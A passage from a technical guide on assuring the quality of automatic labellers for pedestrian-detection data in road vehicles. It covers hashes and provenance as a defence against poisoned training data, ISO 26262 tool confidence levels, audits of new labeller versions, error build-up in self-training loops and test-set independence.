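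The stored hashes also need protection, because someone who can edit both the labels and the hashes can make them match again. A digital signature on the list of hashes helps by showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved the list.

Labels can be wrong even when the hashes match, as in the file with the 1,000 missed pedestrians. Hashes also do not reveal changes made before the developer first calculated them, such as edits to a picture on a website. Even a signature from the car's own camera shows only which device made the recording, not whether someone had put a printed trigger on a wall beside the road.

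Provenance records describe where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards. They support traceability, one of the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800. They also help the developer limit an attack, though they do not stop one. In a pool of a million crops, the 0.1% in Carlini's attack is 1,000, so a single supplier of 40,000 crops could deliver enough altered images for the attack. A developer who knows the source of every crop can inspect the largest untrusted sources first.

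If that supplier turns out to be compromised, deleting its 40,000 crops may not be enough. If the labeller trained on them and then labelled the whole pool, the attack may have affected labels on crops from every other source. The developer then has to retrain the labeller without the suspect data, relabel the pool and retrain the component. This is possible only if the records show which data trained each labeller and which labeller produced each label.

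### Faults in the labelling software

A labeller depends on ordinary software to load images, convert coordinates, translate class names and save results. A small fault in this software can do as much damage as a poor model. Suppose the labeller times out on 1% of the crops and the software saves "no pedestrian" for each. If the failures are random, about 200 of the 20,000 pedestrians lose their labels, which uses up the entire 1% limit. The software should save "no result" instead and send those crops to people.

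Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has a procedure for deciding how much confidence a software tool needs. The developer applies it to each use of the tool:

1. Decide whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one. This is the tool impact, TI1 for no and TI2 for yes.
2. Judge how likely the development process is to prevent or detect such a malfunction. This is the tool error detection level, TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything lower.
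3. Combine the two into a tool confidence level, or TCL.

| Tool impact | Error detection | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the developer has to qualify the tool by one or more of four methods: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool, or development of the tool to a safety standard. The standard's recommendations depend on how dangerous a failure of the final product would be, and they favour the last two methods for the most dangerous failures.

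The same labeller can have different levels in different uses. If it labels only training data, and people label a separate test set, the developer may be able to argue that the test would expose any harmful malfunction. That would justify TD1, and the labeller would need no qualification. But the test set must contain enough examples of every condition. A component that misses 10% of pedestrians at night has a 12% chance of detecting them all in a test with only 20. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, the test would need at least 59 night pedestrians and no misses.

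If the labeller also supplies the test labels, shared errors can go undetected, so without some other check the labeller would be rated TD3 and TCL3. A program that searches for wrong labels is also a tool, and it has an impact on safety because its failures leave errors in place.

This scheme can reasonably be applied to a learned labeller because it depends on what a tool does, and a labeller's output can introduce errors into the component. The two questions about impact and detection make sense whether people wrote the labeller's rules or a network learned them. A fixed version of the labeller is also usually repeatable, so the developer can validate it against reference labels much as they would validate a compiler against known programs.

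The main difficulty is defining a malfunction for an automatic labeller. A compiler that produces wrong code has a fault, which its supplier can describe and users can avoid, but a labeller that misses 5% of pedestrians may be working as its designers expected. No list of known faults covers those misses, and passing a thousand test cases does not show that the labeller will label the next similar image crop correctly.

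Experience from earlier use is also weak evidence that a labeller is reliable. People notice when a compiler crashes, but a pedestrian missed by the labeller goes unnoticed if nobody checks that crop. Under the standard, such experience counts only for the version that was used, so a company that retrains its labeller every month would have to start again each time. The labeller's accuracy also depends on the images, so years of good results in one country may be little evidence of how well it will work in another.

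The most defensible approach is to assess the labelling model separately from the ordinary software around it. Conventional qualification suits the software, with tests for lost results, swapped class names and labels attached to the wrong frame. The developer can use the impact and detection questions to decide how much evidence the model needs, but that evidence has to come from error rates measured in each condition. An audit is still necessary even if the developer calls the labeller "qualified".

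### New versions, sensors and operating domains

A new labeller version may be better on average but worse at night. If both versions label the same pool, the developer does not always need a full new audit to check this. Any pedestrian the new version misses was either missed by the old version too or is among the crops whose labels changed from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian".

Suppose an audit showed with 95% confidence that the old labels missed at most 200 pedestrians. The new version changes 600 labels from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". Experts review all 600 and find 40 real pedestrians, so the new labels miss at most 240. Correcting those 40 brings the limit back to 200. At five seconds a crop, the review takes each expert 50 minutes, compared with about 21 hours for a new audit. As before, the result depends on the experts recognising the pedestrians.

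This shortcut works only for the old pool. The next batch of recordings contains different pedestrians, so the new version needs an audit on them. Each audit can also pass bad labels by chance. If a labeller misses exactly 1% of pedestrians, and each monthly audit has a 5% chance of passing it, it has a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. If a labeller fails several audits and then passes one without having been changed, that pass is weak evidence that its labels are good enough.

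A new sensor usually leaves the old labels valid but makes the labeller's accuracy on new images uncertain. For example, a camera with a wider lens makes distant people look smaller, so a confidence threshold chosen for the old camera may accept too many wrong labels. Moving the camera may also misalign it with the laser scanner. A developer who audits only warm image crops also has to check any new thermal camera.

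When the operating domain changes, the existing labels may not be enough, even if they are all correct. Data recorded on dry roads cannot show how the labeller handles snow or winter clothing. The developer needs reference labels from the new conditions and should check that the written definition of a pedestrian covers what appears there.

If the labeller is a language model on a supplier's server, the supplier may update it without the developer noticing. To check for this, the developer can send the same few hundred crops to the model before each batch and compare the replies with the earlier ones. Because such models can answer the same question differently, the developer first has to measure how much the replies normally vary.

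### A labeller that learns from its own reviewed output

Companies may retrain their labellers repeatedly as new data arrive. In Ashmore and colleagues' general description of machine learning, data from a system in use can feed the next round of training. Waymo uses a model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, so software also helps determine which data receive further attention.

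*DriveFoundry* (2026), from Xiaomi's electric-car business, documents such a loop in unusual detail. The loop produces labels for objects, roads, traffic signals and the reasons for driving decisions. People first label a starting set to train the labelling models. The models then label new data in batches, and people mainly review low-confidence labels, rare scenes and cases where models disagree. The reviewed labels join the training set for the next version. As the models improve, people do less of the labelling and focus more on sampling and difficult cases.

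Before releasing data, the company applies separate checks to each part of the process:

- It tests the rule-based software on cases close to the rules' limits.
- It inspects samples of the models' labels for each category and type of scene, and checks that labels are consistent from frame to frame.
- It compares the answers of different human annotators and checks that the evidence supports them.
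- It checks that each finished record is complete, has a known origin and agrees with the output of other parts of the system.

The correction depends on which check fails. For example, poor results in one type of scene lead to more examples and retraining, while disagreement between annotators leads to clearer instructions. Each record stores its origin, time range, confidence and version. When a corrected label replaces an old one, later training excludes the old label. These controls are sensible, but the published list of checks sets no limit on how many errors may pass.

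If reviewers check mostly uncertain labels, errors can build up as they do in self-training, because a wrong label assigned with high confidence enters the next training set unless a sample inspection catches it.

A simple calculation shows how much the review matters. Suppose each new labeller misses every kind of pedestrian that the previous labels omitted, plus 1% of the rest. Reviewers then restore a fraction s of the missing labels. If q is the share of pedestrians without a label after one round, the share after the next is

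(1 − s) × [q + 0.01 × (1 − q)].

The share of pedestrians without labels levels off at just under 1% if reviewers restore half of the missing labels each round, but reaches 9.6% after ten rounds if they restore none. Reviewers might restore half by day but none at night, because the labeller assigns high confidence to its dark crops. If a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night, the overall share after ten rounds is then only about 1.9%, although almost one in ten night pedestrians has no label. Real labellers will not follow this formula exactly.

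Comparing each version with the one before would show a change of only about one percentage point at night. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the first, using a fixed human-labelled set like the one for self-training. If the set contains 300 night pedestrians, the labeller in this example would miss about 3 of them in the first round and 29 in the tenth.

DriveFoundry keeps such test records out of the training and calibration of both the driving model and the labelling models. It keeps questions and other examples generated from a recording in the same split as the recording, so that questions about a test recording don't end up in the training data. The team also found that a public test set of 644 examples overlaps with publicly available training data, so it reported results on a second set without that overlap.

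Tests can still lack independence when the recordings are kept separate. To test the driving model's answers to "what if" questions, the team used a Qwen language model to write questions and answers, had people correct them, and then used the same Qwen model to grade the driving model, which is built on another Qwen model. The human corrections help, but the grader and the driving model may still share some misconceptions. Another test, on 298 recordings, gives better evidence because people judged the explanations without knowing which model had written them.

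A fixed test set also loses value with use. In the process Ashmore and colleagues describe, the developer returns to the data or the training when a component fails verification. The developer can learn something about the test each time, and after many rounds the labeller may perform better on that test than on the road. Keeping a second set sealed until a release is nearly ready reduces this problem. The developer should add recordings from new conditions to the fixed set, but report results on the original part separately so that they remain comparable with earlier ones.

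### Records and events that call for new checks

The developer can reuse earlier evidence only if the records show exactly what it covered. For each release, these should include:

- the source, date, sensor and location of each recording, with its hash
- the version of the labeller, its training data, threshold and instructions, and the versions of the surrounding software
- each label's definition, confidence score and history of changes, including who or what made them
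- the audit samples, the experts' original answers, and the error limits set beforehand
- the division into training, calibration and test data, and a list of everyone who has used the test results to make decisions
- the components that learned from each version of the labels or were tested on them.

With these records, the developer can match each event to the measurements it affects.

| Event | What to measure again |
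|---|---|
| New labeller version, threshold or instruction | Labels that changed in the old pool; error in each condition on new recordings; how many of the new version's misses the checking software finds |
| Update to the surrounding software or a supplier's hosted model | Output on a fixed set of crops; if it differs more than usual, treat the update as a new labeller version |
| New, moved or recalibrated sensor | Alignment between sensors; label error and confidence thresholds on new recordings |
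| New country, road type, season or other operating condition | Label error in that condition, using new reference labels; how well the experts recognise pedestrians there |
| Changed definition of a label | Reference labels affected by the change, then the labeller's error against them |
| Retraining on reviewed labels | Error in each condition on the fixed human-labelled set, compared with the first version as well as the last |
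| Failed integrity check or compromised source | The affected files and every labeller trained on them; label error after relabelling; the retrained component's results on trusted data |
| Failure on the road that may come from a wrong label | How often the same error occurs in the training and test labels; the component's miss rate in that condition |
| No known change for a set period, such as three months | Label error in a random sample of recent recordings, with enough items from rare conditions |
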